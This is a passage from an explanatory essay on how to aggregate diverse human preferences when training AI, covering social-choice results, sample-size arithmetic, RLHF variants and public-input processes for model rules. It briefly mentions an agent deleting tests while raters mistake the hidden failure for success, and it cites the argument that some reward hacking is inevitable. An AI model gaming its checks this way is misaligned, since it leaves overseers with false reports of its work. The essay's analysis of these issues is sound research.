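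Philippe Mongin, another economist, called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. He also proved that the problem goes beyond odd cases. Roughly, if people's beliefs and utilities are varied enough, and society's preferences have to obey the expected utility axioms and respect every unanimous preference, then society must adopt one person's beliefs and utilities.

Partial observation complicates the repairs that force a reward model to respect unanimous preferences. This guarantee is attractive when raters understand what they are comparing, but if they all mistake a hidden failure for a success, the model must make the same mistake.

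In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed respecting unanimity only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its beliefs must be a weighted average of individual beliefs. If the two men's utilities have equal weight, any such average rules out the duel.

Averaging beliefs makes little sense when someone can check the facts. If an agent's full record shows whether it deleted the tests, the raters' average guess adds nothing. Averaging is more reasonable for open questions, such as how many people will use a new tram, but it counts a rumour as much as a careful forecast unless someone decides whose beliefs get more weight. Using the AI's own forecast might be more accurate, but it would let the AI's developers influence the outcome through its beliefs as well as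 its target.

Arguably, we should respect people's choices even when their beliefs conflict. Many people would say that two friends are entitled to bet on a football match even if both expect to win. That argument is much weaker for raters, who have not agreed to take a risk and are only trying to say which log is better. Developers could instead ask raters how good each possible outcome would be, and use other evidence to work out which one occurred. This separates values from beliefs, but someone would have to list the outcomes, and raters would have to judge ones they may find hard to imagine.

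## How much data and communication would an accurate answer need?

Suppose raters understand every outcome, answer honestly and use the same scale from 0 to 1. Estimating the average rating of one policy is then easy. If a developer picks n people at random, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows that the chance of their average being off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). To get within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the developer needs

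n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,445

So about 18,500 people are enough. The formula doesn't include population size, so the same number works for a large city and for the whole world.

### Many plans, rare situations and missing people

To find the best of the town's billion plans, developers need every average to be accurate at once. Otherwise, the plan with the highest estimate may rank first only because its sample happened to overrate it. Splitting the 5% chance of error among K plans replaces ln(2/0.05) with ln(2K/0.05). The number of people needed therefore grows slowly, from about 53,000 for 1,000 plans to about 122,000 for all 2^30. But each person would have to rate a billion plans, for a total of about 130 trillion ratings.

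Having many situations is less of a problem if the goal is only to estimate an average. If each person rates one randomly chosen chatbot conversation, 18,445 ratings are enough to estimate the average over people and conversations. But a situation that arises once in a million conversations has less than a 2% chance of appearing in that sample. It would take about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

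Missing a catastrophe hardly matters if the worst possible rating is 0, but it could matter a great deal if a catastrophe rates −1,000 and ordinary replies rate between 0 and 1. The required sample size grows with the square of the range of possible ratings, so the same guarantee would take more than 18 billion ratings on this wider scale.

The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in the sample. If 10% of people never answer surveys, and they would rate the policy 0.3 lower than everyone else, the estimate will be 0.03 too high no matter how many other people respond.

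### How much communication does agreement take?

Another way to measure the difficulty is to count how much people and AI systems would have to tell each other. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) does this for N agents, who can be people or AI systems, and M objectives, such as helpfulness or privacy. Each objective assigns a score from 0 to 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents have different information and may start with different beliefs about which states are likely. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for each objective, the expected scores of any two agents differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

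Nayebi gives three main bounds, each up to a constant factor:

- Whatever method the agents use, some cases require at least M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.
- Some cases require at least M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits if the agents first reconcile their starting beliefs by a particular procedure and each bit carries only limited evidence. Here ν measures how far apart those beliefs are.
- One method always succeeds within M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

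The table sets the constants to 1 and assumes 15 objectives, 2^30 states, and ε, δ and ν all equal to 0.1:

| | 2 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, any method | 200 bits | 50 million bits |
| Lower bound, narrower class of methods | 6.4 billion bits | 1.6 × 10^15 bits |
| Upper bound | 69 billion messages | 3.4 × 10^28 messages |

The first row of the table doesn't support Nayebi's strong conclusion that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Fifty million bits is about six megabytes, roughly the size of a photo. The number of bits is proportional to M, so it becomes unmanageable only if there are astronomically many objectives, such as a separate one for every state of the world. Real values presumably have more structure than that.

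The second row is more worrying, but it depends on the agents' starting beliefs and the method they use. Aaronson (2005) proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents with the same starting beliefs can, with high probability, agree to within ε by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each knows. For ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 bits.

Combining people's preferences also doesn't require them to agree. The three users in the chatbot example can still disagree about reply A while a developer averages their utilities of 10, 2 and 2. If each person only has to make their own view clear to the AI, the number of conversations is proportional to N, while the number of pairs of people is proportional to N². With 8 billion people, 15 objectives and ε = 0.01, replacing N² with N reduces the first bound from about 800 exabytes to 100 gigabytes, and sampling reduces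 it much further.

Even when everyone does have to agree, N² may be too high an estimate of the communication needed. In an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the proof uses an example where each agent holds a private number and the objective is the sum of these numbers. It adds up the communication needed for every pair, but one message can help many pairs agree. The agents could form a line, pass a running total from one end to the other, and then pass the result back. That takes 2(N − 1) messages, so the communication needed in this example grows roughly in proportion to N. Some other example might still need N².

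The framework also treats the objectives as shared, so agents disagree only because their beliefs differ. It can represent two residents who want different things only if each resident's utility is a separate objective. Their neighbours then have no reason to all agree on the value of either objective.

Nayebi's results about rare events are more relevant to aggregation. When agents have limited computing power and learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, they may need at least 1/ν samples to notice a difference of size ν, which can be an enormous number if the difference concerns a very unlikely state. Nayebi concludes that when there are very many states, some *reward hacking* (scoring well on the target in ways people didn't want) is inevitable. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, which could help with the one-in-a-million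 conversation if developers can identify it in advance.

Nayebi also recommends a short list of objectives that people can agree on. This reduces the amount of communication needed, but an AI may sacrifice whatever the list omits, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. The risk is probably smaller for Nayebi's own candidate, *corrigibility*, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down, because people can still intervene if they notice the damage in time.

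### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue that no version of RLHF can have all three of these properties:

- **Representativeness:** the system's estimate of a policy's average value to the population is within ε of the true average.
- **Tractability:** the data and computation needed grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
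- **Robustness:** under a randomly drawn disturbance, such as corrupted data or a change in what users ask, the policy's average value stays above some minimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

They claim that achieving the first and third together takes at least on the order of

κ × 2^d / (ε² × n × δ)

operations, where d is the number of dimensions of the context. Each additional dimension doubles the cost, and with 50 dimensions 2^d is about 10^15.

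The researchers say in the abstract that they prove an exponential bound, but the paper contains no derivation of it. They state the trilemma only informally and refer to "complexity sketches" when discussing limitations. They never define κ. Elsewhere in the paper, n is the size of the population, so the formula implies that representing more people takes less work, which is the opposite of what they argue.

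The definitions don't seem to require exponential amounts of data either, at least for checking a given policy. Sahoo and colleagues define representativeness by the error in one average, and about 18,500 random people are enough for ε = 0.01. They say that true global representation needs 10 million to 100 million samples, but 10 million ratings would be enough to estimate a separate average for each of about 540 groups with the same accuracy.

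Robustness can be checked in a similar way, because the definition involves random disturbances, not the worst possible one. If a policy passes 2,995 randomly drawn disturbances, developers can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than one in 1,000. Estimating all 2,995 averages to within 0.01 would take about 175 million ratings. That is a lot, but the number doesn't double with each dimension of the context. *Finding* a policy that passes could be much harder. Guaranteeing good behaviour in all 2^d contexts could also be much harder, if behaviour in one gives no information about the others, but the paper would have to define robustness as good behaviour in every context and prove the result.

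The definition of representativeness also doesn't measure how a system treats minorities, which is one of the researchers' main concerns. Suppose a policy gives 98 residents a value of 1 and the two wheelchair users a value of 0. A system that correctly estimates the average as 0.98 is perfectly representative by this definition. Requiring accurate estimates for each group would reveal the wheelchair users' low rating. For a group that is 2% of the population, developers would need to sample about 920,000 people at random, or 18,445 if they can find and sample the group directly. Developers would still have to decide how much the group's low rating should count.

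### How many times should each person answer?

All these sample sizes are for numerical ratings on a common scale, but RLHF usually collects comparisons. Gölz and colleagues showed that one comparison per person can fail to identify the option with the highest average utility, however many people take part. Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how much repetition would solve this in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* They assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, choosing one option over another with probability σ(β × utility gap), and that β is known and the same for everyone.

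In an example with β = 5, everyone in the first town has a 55% chance of choosing reply A over reply B. In the second town, 80% of people have a 68.5% chance of choosing A, and the other 20% have a 1% chance.

| | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A, one comparison each | 55% | 55% |
| Choose A twice, two comparisons each | 30% | 38% |
| Average utility of A minus that of B | 0.04 | −0.06 |

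With only one comparison per person, we can't tell the two towns apart, even though A is better in Town 1 and B is better in Town 2. A second comparison from each person reveals the difference, because the people in Town 2 who strongly prefer B almost never choose A.

More comparisons give more information of this kind. If p is a person's chance of choosing A, their utility gap is

(1/β) × [(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …]

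Here p² and p³ are the chances of choosing A two and three times in a row, and later terms follow the same pattern. If each person repeats the comparison d times, developers can estimate the first d terms without knowing p. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so if average utilities differ by at least ε, the number of repetitions needed is proportional to log(1/ε). Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. Estimating each person's utility gap and averaging the results can take at least on the order of 1/ε² repetitions, because the standard estimate is biased when each person answers only a few times.

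The constant can be large. For ε = 0.01, the error formula in one of their proofs guarantees enough accuracy with 18 repetitions when β = 1 and with about 640 when β = 5. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and other methods may need fewer repetitions. But as in Gölz and colleagues' results, more consistent raters are harder to learn from.

Another of their methods usually collects very few comparisons but occasionally collects many, and gives the long sequences extra weight. In simulations, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task. Existing data often lack even that much repetition. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from the comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were not repeated judgments of the same pair.

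Repeating a question works only if each answer is independent of the others. Someone who sees the same two replies 18 times will probably remember their first answer and repeat it, so a mild preference would look like a strong one. Asking again weeks later might help, but people's views could change in the meantime.

### Which assumptions make the problem manageable?

The most useful assumption is that people's utilities have a simple structure. If 122,000 residents describe their utility functions, developers can estimate the average utility of all billion plans to within 0.01. How much each resident has to report depends on how the 30 issues interact:

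| Interactions between issues | Numbers per resident | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3.7 million |
| Each issue interacts only with the next in a line | 59 | 7.2 million |
| Any two issues can interact | 465 | 57 million |
| Unrestricted | 1,073,741,823 | 130 trillion |

The second row also makes the best plan easy to find. A computer can work along the line, recording the best way to settle the earlier issues for each choice on the current one, in a few hundred steps at most. Nayebi suggests exploiting this kind of structure, including more complicated networks of interactions that a computer can still break into small pieces. When any two issues can interact, no known method is fast in every case, but with only 30 issues a computer can check every plan.

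Assuming that similar options have similar utilities helps mainly when only a few features matter. If developers need to distinguish ten levels of each feature, two features give 100 combinations, six give a million and thirty give 10^30.

Structure doesn't remove the need for a random sample, a common scale and a way to find rare disasters. If the assumed structure is wrong, more data of the same kind won't correct the error. Developers can partly test for this error by asking roughly 18,500 new people to rate the plan the AI chose. If those people understand the plan's consequences, their average rating will show whether it is as good as the model predicted, but not whether a better plan was available.

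## Which learning methods cope with people who differ and data that are sparse?

If each person gives a single anonymous comparison, even unlimited data may not show which reply has the highest average utility. To do better, developers have to collect more than single comparisons or assume something about how people differ. Researchers have tried both, but most of their methods still leave developers to decide whose preferences should prevail.

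### A spread of scores for each output

*Hidden context* is anything that affects a rater's judgment but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater is or what instructions they had. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed how to detect it in ordinary comparison data. Their method gives each output a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

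P(a random rater prefers a to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

Anonymous comparisons can reveal how widely scores for a reply vary, because a model with one score per reply sometimes can't fit the comparisons. Suppose people split evenly between replies A and B, and 92% prefer C to B. A model with one score per reply must predict that 92% also prefer C to A. If only 63% do, a model that gives each reply a distribution of scores can still fit all three figures. For example, A, B and C could have means of 0, 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The wide spread for A suggests that people disagree about it.

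To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²)

The r² value is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs. The rest comes from hidden context. For B and C alone, r² is 0.5, and adding A lowers it to 0.07.

They tested the measure on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined value showed a conflict between the instructions, even though the model had no information that there were two sets. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so r² values are comparable only within one version.

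The researchers also tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer pessimistically, by penalising a wide spread, lowered the rate to 20.3% with the normal version and 13.4% with the other version. The models' accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by about two percentage points.

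Pessimism suits jailbreaks because a wide spread in that case signals possible harm. It could be a mistake when a few people benefit greatly. In an example from the same paper, most users of a college admissions chatbot are too well off to want information about grants for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 10 to the other 20%. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 4.4. A normal distribution with these values has a 5th percentile of about −6, although nobody loses more than 1. The information would get a low pessimistic score because it helps some students so much.

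The method also can't distinguish a wide spread caused by people wanting different things from one caused by careless answers. Developers have to investigate the cause and then decide how much disagreement should count against an output.

### Locating a person with a few answers

If developers know which comparisons came from the same person, they can model each person separately. Few people give enough answers to train a reward model for them alone, so these methods assume that everyone's preferences are built from the same few components.

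Park and colleagues analyse a general version in which a shared function compresses each output's embedding to k numbers, and each user's reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Training fits the shared function and everyone's weights together. For a new user, developers freeze the shared function and fit only that user's k weights. The margin of error for each user has two main parts. One shrinks as comparisons from all users accumulate, and the other is roughly proportional to k divided by the number of comparisons from that user.

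A few answers can be enough to estimate a new user's weights when k is small. Suppose there are two components, detail and warmth, and half of the earlier users had weights of (2, 0) while the other half had (0, 2). A new user chooses between a reply with one extra point of detail and a reply with one extra point of warmth. Under the Bradley–Terry model, users of the first type choose the detailed reply 88% of the time, and users of the second type choose it 12% of the time. If the new user picks the warm reply, the probability that they are of the second type rises from 50% to 88%. A second such choice raises it to 98%.

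But the new user may just want short replies, and the warm reply may have been the shorter one both times. If the earlier users never differed over length, the shared components may not include it. The model will then assign a 98% probability to this person valuing warmth, and will recommend long, warm replies. Collecting more of this person's choices would help only if the model could represent a preference for short replies. Park and colleagues' guarantees exclude this case by assuming that the shared components can express everyone's true reward. They also assume that the users in the training data are diverse enough for their weights to span all k dimensions.

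In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe related methods that use a handful of each user's choices to estimate a *latent variable*, a short list of numbers for that user. Variational preference learning, for example, trains a second network to estimate these numbers from a user's comparisons, so developers don't have to fit new weights for each user. Other methods adapt a shared model to each person with a *low-rank adapter*, a small set of extra parameters.

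The evidence for these methods is mixed. Bose and colleagues achieved a large gain on PRISM, but participants in Kirk and colleagues' study only slightly preferred a model tuned to their own ratings. The methods also don't determine how to combine different people's weights. A chatbot can use each person's weights for that person's replies, but a town with one budget still has to combine them.

### One reward model for each group

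When individuals give too few answers to model each person separately, developers can sort them into groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use an *expectation-maximisation* algorithm, which alternates between assigning each person to the group whose reward model best explains their choices and refitting each group's model to its members' choices.

The researchers prove that the gap between a single reward model's parameters and a group's own parameters is at least proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the feedback. The bound also grows with how distinctive the group's preferences are. In their experiment with film reviews, a majority of simulated raters cared about positive sentiment and a minority cared about conciseness. A language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but ignored conciseness.

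Their remedy is to train one policy that maximises the average reward of whichever group does worst. In the example of the three chatbot replies, User 1 has utilities of 10, 1 and 5 for A, B and C, and the other two users have 2, 10 and 5. If those two form one group, the best policy without a KL penalty gives A 53% of the time and B 47% of the time. Both groups then average 5.8, compared with 5 if the chatbot always gives C. So an egalitarian objective doesn't necessarily produce the compromise reply. Group size also has no effect on the result, so splitting or merging groups can change whom the policy protects.

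The objective also depends on how well off each group is, which Bradley–Terry scores can't show. Adding 5 to all of User 1's scores fits the choices equally well but lowers the probability of A from 53% to 24%. More generally, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards, plus a constant, give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices. This rules out the worst-off-group objective and Nash welfare unless developers have some other way to compare how well off people are, but it doesn't prove that the average is fairer.

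Grouping is also difficult in practice. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) tested Chakraborty and colleagues' grouping algorithm on simulated people who each made five comparisons. Two groups gave a better estimate of average preferences than a single reward model, but results got worse with three or five groups, perhaps because each group had too little data. According to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing rewards makes MaxMin-RLHF unstable to train, and the extra reward models require a lot of computation.

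### Ensembles that reproduce the vote

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each a weight, without using groups or rater identities. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For example, no single list of scores can reproduce a Condorcet cycle in which two-thirds of people prefer reply A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, but three equally weighted models can if they rank the replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B.

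A small ensemble of models can represent a large population. Suppose developers could train k models, each copying the preferences of one randomly chosen person. If a share p of the population prefers one output, the expected squared error of the sample's share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So 25 models are enough to keep the expected squared error at or below 0.01, whatever the size of the population. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed is in general at most proportional to one divided by the permitted error. But finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

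Their practical method builds the ensemble one model at a time. The first model learns to predict the share of raters who prefer each output. Each later model learns to correct the remaining error, and the developers then readjust all the weights. The method requires several raters per comparison. The four test datasets had between 3.5 and 10 on average, and in one of them the raters were models. The researchers trained eight reward models on each dataset and measured the error on new prompts. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than the best possible single model that picks one side of each pair.

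That benchmark is easy to beat. If 63% of people prefer a reply, a model that can only predict 0% or 100% is off by at least 37 percentage points. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives a probability and could predict 63% exactly, so the experiment doesn't show that ensembles predict votes better than standard reward models. The advantage of ensembles is that each member has a consistent ranking and can train its own policy.

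The members of an ensemble may not correspond to any real group of people, however. Suppose half the population votes for strict answers about gambling, and half, possibly the same people, votes for strict answers about divorce. An ensemble of two models can reproduce these votes if one model is strict about both topics and the other about neither, or if one is strict only about gambling and the other only about divorce. Developers can't tell which ensemble better matches the population without knowing which votes came from the same person.

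An ensemble could also include a model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove a limit on the total weight of such outliers, but the limit is weak when people often disagree. In one dataset the average majority was 63%, so even the best single ranking would disagree with a random rater about 37% of the time. With that much disagreement, the limit on outliers is at least 59% of the total weight.

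Once developers have an ensemble, they still have to decide how to use it. They can show users several replies, merge the replies into one, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

### What richer answers reveal

Many of these difficulties arise because different populations can produce the same votes. Suppose everyone in one town is indifferent between two plans and chooses at random, while in another town half the residents strongly prefer one plan and half strongly prefer the other. Both towns split 50–50 if each person compares the plans once. When each person compares them twice, half the people in the first town contradict themselves, but nobody in the second does.

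Let p be a person's chance of choosing the first plan. With one comparison per person, we can learn the average of p across the population. With a second, we can also learn the average of p², and therefore the variance of p, which is 0 in the first town and 0.25 in the second. Aiyer and Shao prove their lower bound on repeated comparisons by constructing two populations that have the same averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, but opposite rankings by average utility. No method can distinguish these populations using only d comparisons per person.

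The difference between the two towns matters if developers care about more than the average. In an example from the survey by Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare is 2 for the first and 1.73 for the second. One comparison per person isn't enough to tell which response has the broader appeal. The survey describes results showing that two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of voter types if people's utilities are weighted sums of known features and some further conditions hold.

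The second comparison can use a different pair of plans with the same trade-off between nightlife and parks, as long as the features capture everything that matters. This reduces the risk that people will just remember their previous answer.

Asking people to choose the best of three options can also reveal more than pairwise comparisons. Suppose a town is considering a tram, a red bus and a blue bus:

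| | Town 1: half want a tram, half want a bus of either colour | Town 2: every ranking is equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Any two options | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Best of three: tram | 50% | 33% |
| Best of three: red bus | 25% | 33% |
| Best of three: blue bus | 25% | 33% |

The three-way choice shows that people in Town 1 who like one bus also like the other. The survey cites a result that best-of-three choices identify essentially everything about the distribution of preferences, under suitable assumptions about how utilities vary together.

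Response times may provide similar information without extra work for the people choosing, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the first pair of towns, indifferent residents would probably take longer to choose than residents with strong views. But response times also depend on the length of the replies, how fast people read and whether someone interrupts them. Developers would have to separate out these effects before treating a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference.

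### Training a policy directly

Direct preference optimisation scores replies without fitting a reward model. A reply's score is the log of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, multiplied by a constant. When people differ, the method has the same bias toward Borda winners as standard RLHF. Shirali and colleagues looked for ways to make it maximise average reward instead.

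The error comes from the curve in the Bradley–Terry model. The standard method assumes that the vote share is σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and m is the average utility gap between two replies. In fact it is the average of σ(gap) over all users. Shirali and colleagues use a closer approximation:

vote share ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V

Here σ″ is the second derivative of σ, and V is the variance of the gap across users. The paper proves that standard estimation methods can't reliably learn V from anonymous comparisons. But if developers have pairs of labels from the same person, they can train a model to predict how often one person makes both choices, and calculate V from its predictions.

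Suppose half the users prefer one reply to another by 2 and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 1, and the first reply gets 69% of the votes. The standard method estimates this gap as 0.80, while the corrected formula gives 1.01.

The correction works less well when people differ more. Aouad and colleagues describe a case where most people mildly prefer one reply and a minority strongly prefers the other. If 70% prefer the first by 1 and 30% prefer the second by 5, the average gap is −0.8 in favor of the second reply, but the first still gets 51% of the votes. Average gaps of −1.98, 0.10 and 1.88 all satisfy the corrected formula, and none is close to the true value of −0.8.

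In a small simulation with three types of user, the standard method favoured replies in the middle, although replies near the two extremes had the highest average reward. The correction shifted the policy toward the extremes, and a stronger correction than the theory recommends shifted it further.

With a label from every type of user for every pair of replies, an exact method is possible. It relies on the fact that σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t. If the types choose independently, then

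P(all prefer the first reply) / P(all prefer the second) = e^(sum of the gaps)

So the unanimous cases reveal the sum of the gaps, and therefore the average. Suppose three equally common types have gaps of 1, 1 and −3. The average gap is −0.33, so the second reply should win, but the first gets 50.3% of all votes. Among the unanimous cases, 73% favour the second reply. However, the method discards the 91% of cases that are not unanimous.

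Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods cannot avoid this waste when there are more than three types of user, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the training loss depends on the replies only through the probabilities that the new and starting policies give them. Under these conditions, any loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every case of disagreement. Unanimity usually becomes rarer as the number of types grows. Developers can avoid the waste by training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and using the average to relabel the data, but direct training was meant to make reward models unnecessary.

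The researchers also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on chatbot replies, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The unanimous-case method raised the policy's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. With separate reward models, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. But they resampled the simulated users' choices for each pair until all three agreed. Real raters would not provide unlimited new answers, so the test doesn't measure the effect of discarding data.

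### Assuming that differences are symmetric

Aouad and colleagues' *sign estimator* needs only one anonymous comparison per person. It trains a reward model to rank the two options as the person did in as many comparisons as possible, ignoring the size of the gap between their scores. The model therefore ranks each pair as the majority does, as far as its structure allows.

If people's differences from the average are symmetric, the majority prefers the reply with the higher average utility. When two replies have equal averages, each person who prefers the first by some amount is matched by someone who prefers the second by the same amount, so the vote is tied. Raising the first reply's average gives it a majority. Majority preferences therefore follow the order of the averages and cannot form a Condorcet cycle.

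Standard RLHF is biased even when people's differences are symmetric. If the feature differences between replies follow a normal distribution, RLHF effectively weights each person's utilities by the average of p(1 − p), where p is their chance of choosing a given reply. p(1 − p) is 0.20 for someone who chooses one reply 73% of the time, but 0.007 for someone who chooses it 99.3% of the time. So the people who care most, or are most certain, get very little weight.

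The researchers tested their method on 200 "digital twins", which a language model simulated from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. The twins compared answers from 43,834 pairs. With 200,000 comparisons, standard RLHF's feature weights were at an angle of 63° to the true average weights, and the sign estimator's were at 41°. Standard RLHF ranked about 13% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with under 8% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator did better even though the twins' preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. Exaggerating the differences between the twins widened its lead.

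Real people may differ less symmetrically than the twins. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users were far more alike than real ones, and scaling up every difference by the same factor doesn't make a symmetric population lopsided. In the example where 70% mildly prefer one reply and 30% strongly prefer the other, the sign estimator picks the reply with 51% of the votes, which is the wrong one. It would also choose against the two wheelchair users if the other 98 residents slightly preferred to spend the money elsewhere. The symmetry assumption is therefore least plausible when a small group has a strong need.

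In Aouad and colleagues' guarantee, the error shrinks slowly, with roughly the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as many comparisons. Earlier methods for equally general populations have much worse rates, which deteriorate further as the number of features grows.

### The methods compared

| Method | Data it needs | What it learns | Main test result | Choice it leaves open |
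|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Anonymous comparisons | A spread of scores for each output | Preferred jailbroken answers 13.4% of the time, against 25.1% for a standard model | How much disagreement should count against an output |
| Shared components | Several comparisons per person | A few weights for each person | 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, against 62.5% for one reward model (Bose and colleagues) | How to combine people's rewards |
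| MaxMin-RLHF | Several comparisons per person | A reward model for each group | Two groups beat one reward model, but three or five did worse than two (Aouad and colleagues) | How many groups to have, and how to compare their welfare |
| Pairwise calibrated ensemble | Several raters per comparison | Reward models that together match the vote | Two to four models beat any single yes-or-no model | Which model's reply to give |
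| Paired-label correction | Two labels from the same person | A policy for the approximate average | Moved a simulated policy closer to the best one | Whether to maximise the average |
| Unanimous-case training | A label from every type of user | A policy for the exact average | 71.7% agreement with the average, against 67.4% | Who counts as a type |
| Sign estimator | Anonymous comparisons and symmetric differences | The order of average utilities | Under 8% disagreement with the average, against about 13% | Whether to maximise the average |

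## Can public deliberation and written principles stand in for everyone's full preferences?

Every method in that table leaves developers a choice, such as how many groups to have or whether to maximise the average. They could instead ask the public to agree on a few written principles. The town might put statements such as "every public building must have step-free access" to its residents, who would vote on them, reword them and add their own. Each principle that settles one of the 30 yes/no issues halves the number of possible plans, so settling ten issues cuts a billion plans to about a million.

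This reduces the number of dimensions by choice, whereas factor analysis does it statistically, and the results can differ. Factor analysis discards clean air, but a vote would rank it first if somebody proposed it. Voting on principles may also help the two wheelchair users. The other 98 residents don't need step-free access themselves, but many would probably agree that the town should provide it.

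### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot trained with Constitutional AI (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The group was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform, to vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

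Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. Anthropic kept statements that both groups supported, merged similar ones, and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers. About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. It left out statements that divided the groups, such as one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and another putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. It therefore doesn't settle that dispute, and a model trained on it has to handle such cases some other way.

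*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer. None of these measures shows whether the model behaved as the participants intended.

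The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. For Claude 3, released in 2024, the company added one principle from it, about being understanding of and accessible to disabled people. Anthropic's staff, with comments from outside experts and Claude models, wrote the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026.

### How public input reached OpenAI's Model Spec

In its 2025 consultation on the Model Spec, OpenAI asked each participant to rank four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain the rankings, then tried to infer rules from these judgments. A reasoning model also ranked the same replies by applying the Spec. OpenAI found that participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. (If this counts pairs of replies, a random ranking would score 50%.) The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism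 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher realised that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed, but no researcher could read a million people's responses.

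OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. It did not adopt looser rules on erotica or on political content tailored to particular audiences. Participants had judged each prompt on its own, so they had little reason to think about risks such as mass political persuasion, which the reviewers did consider. That may justify overruling the participants, but it also means OpenAI didn't learn what they would have wanted after considering those risks. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

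OpenAI still writes the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the result. Public input is also less likely to change the rules with the highest authority, which users and developers can't override. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

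### Voting on which value is wiser

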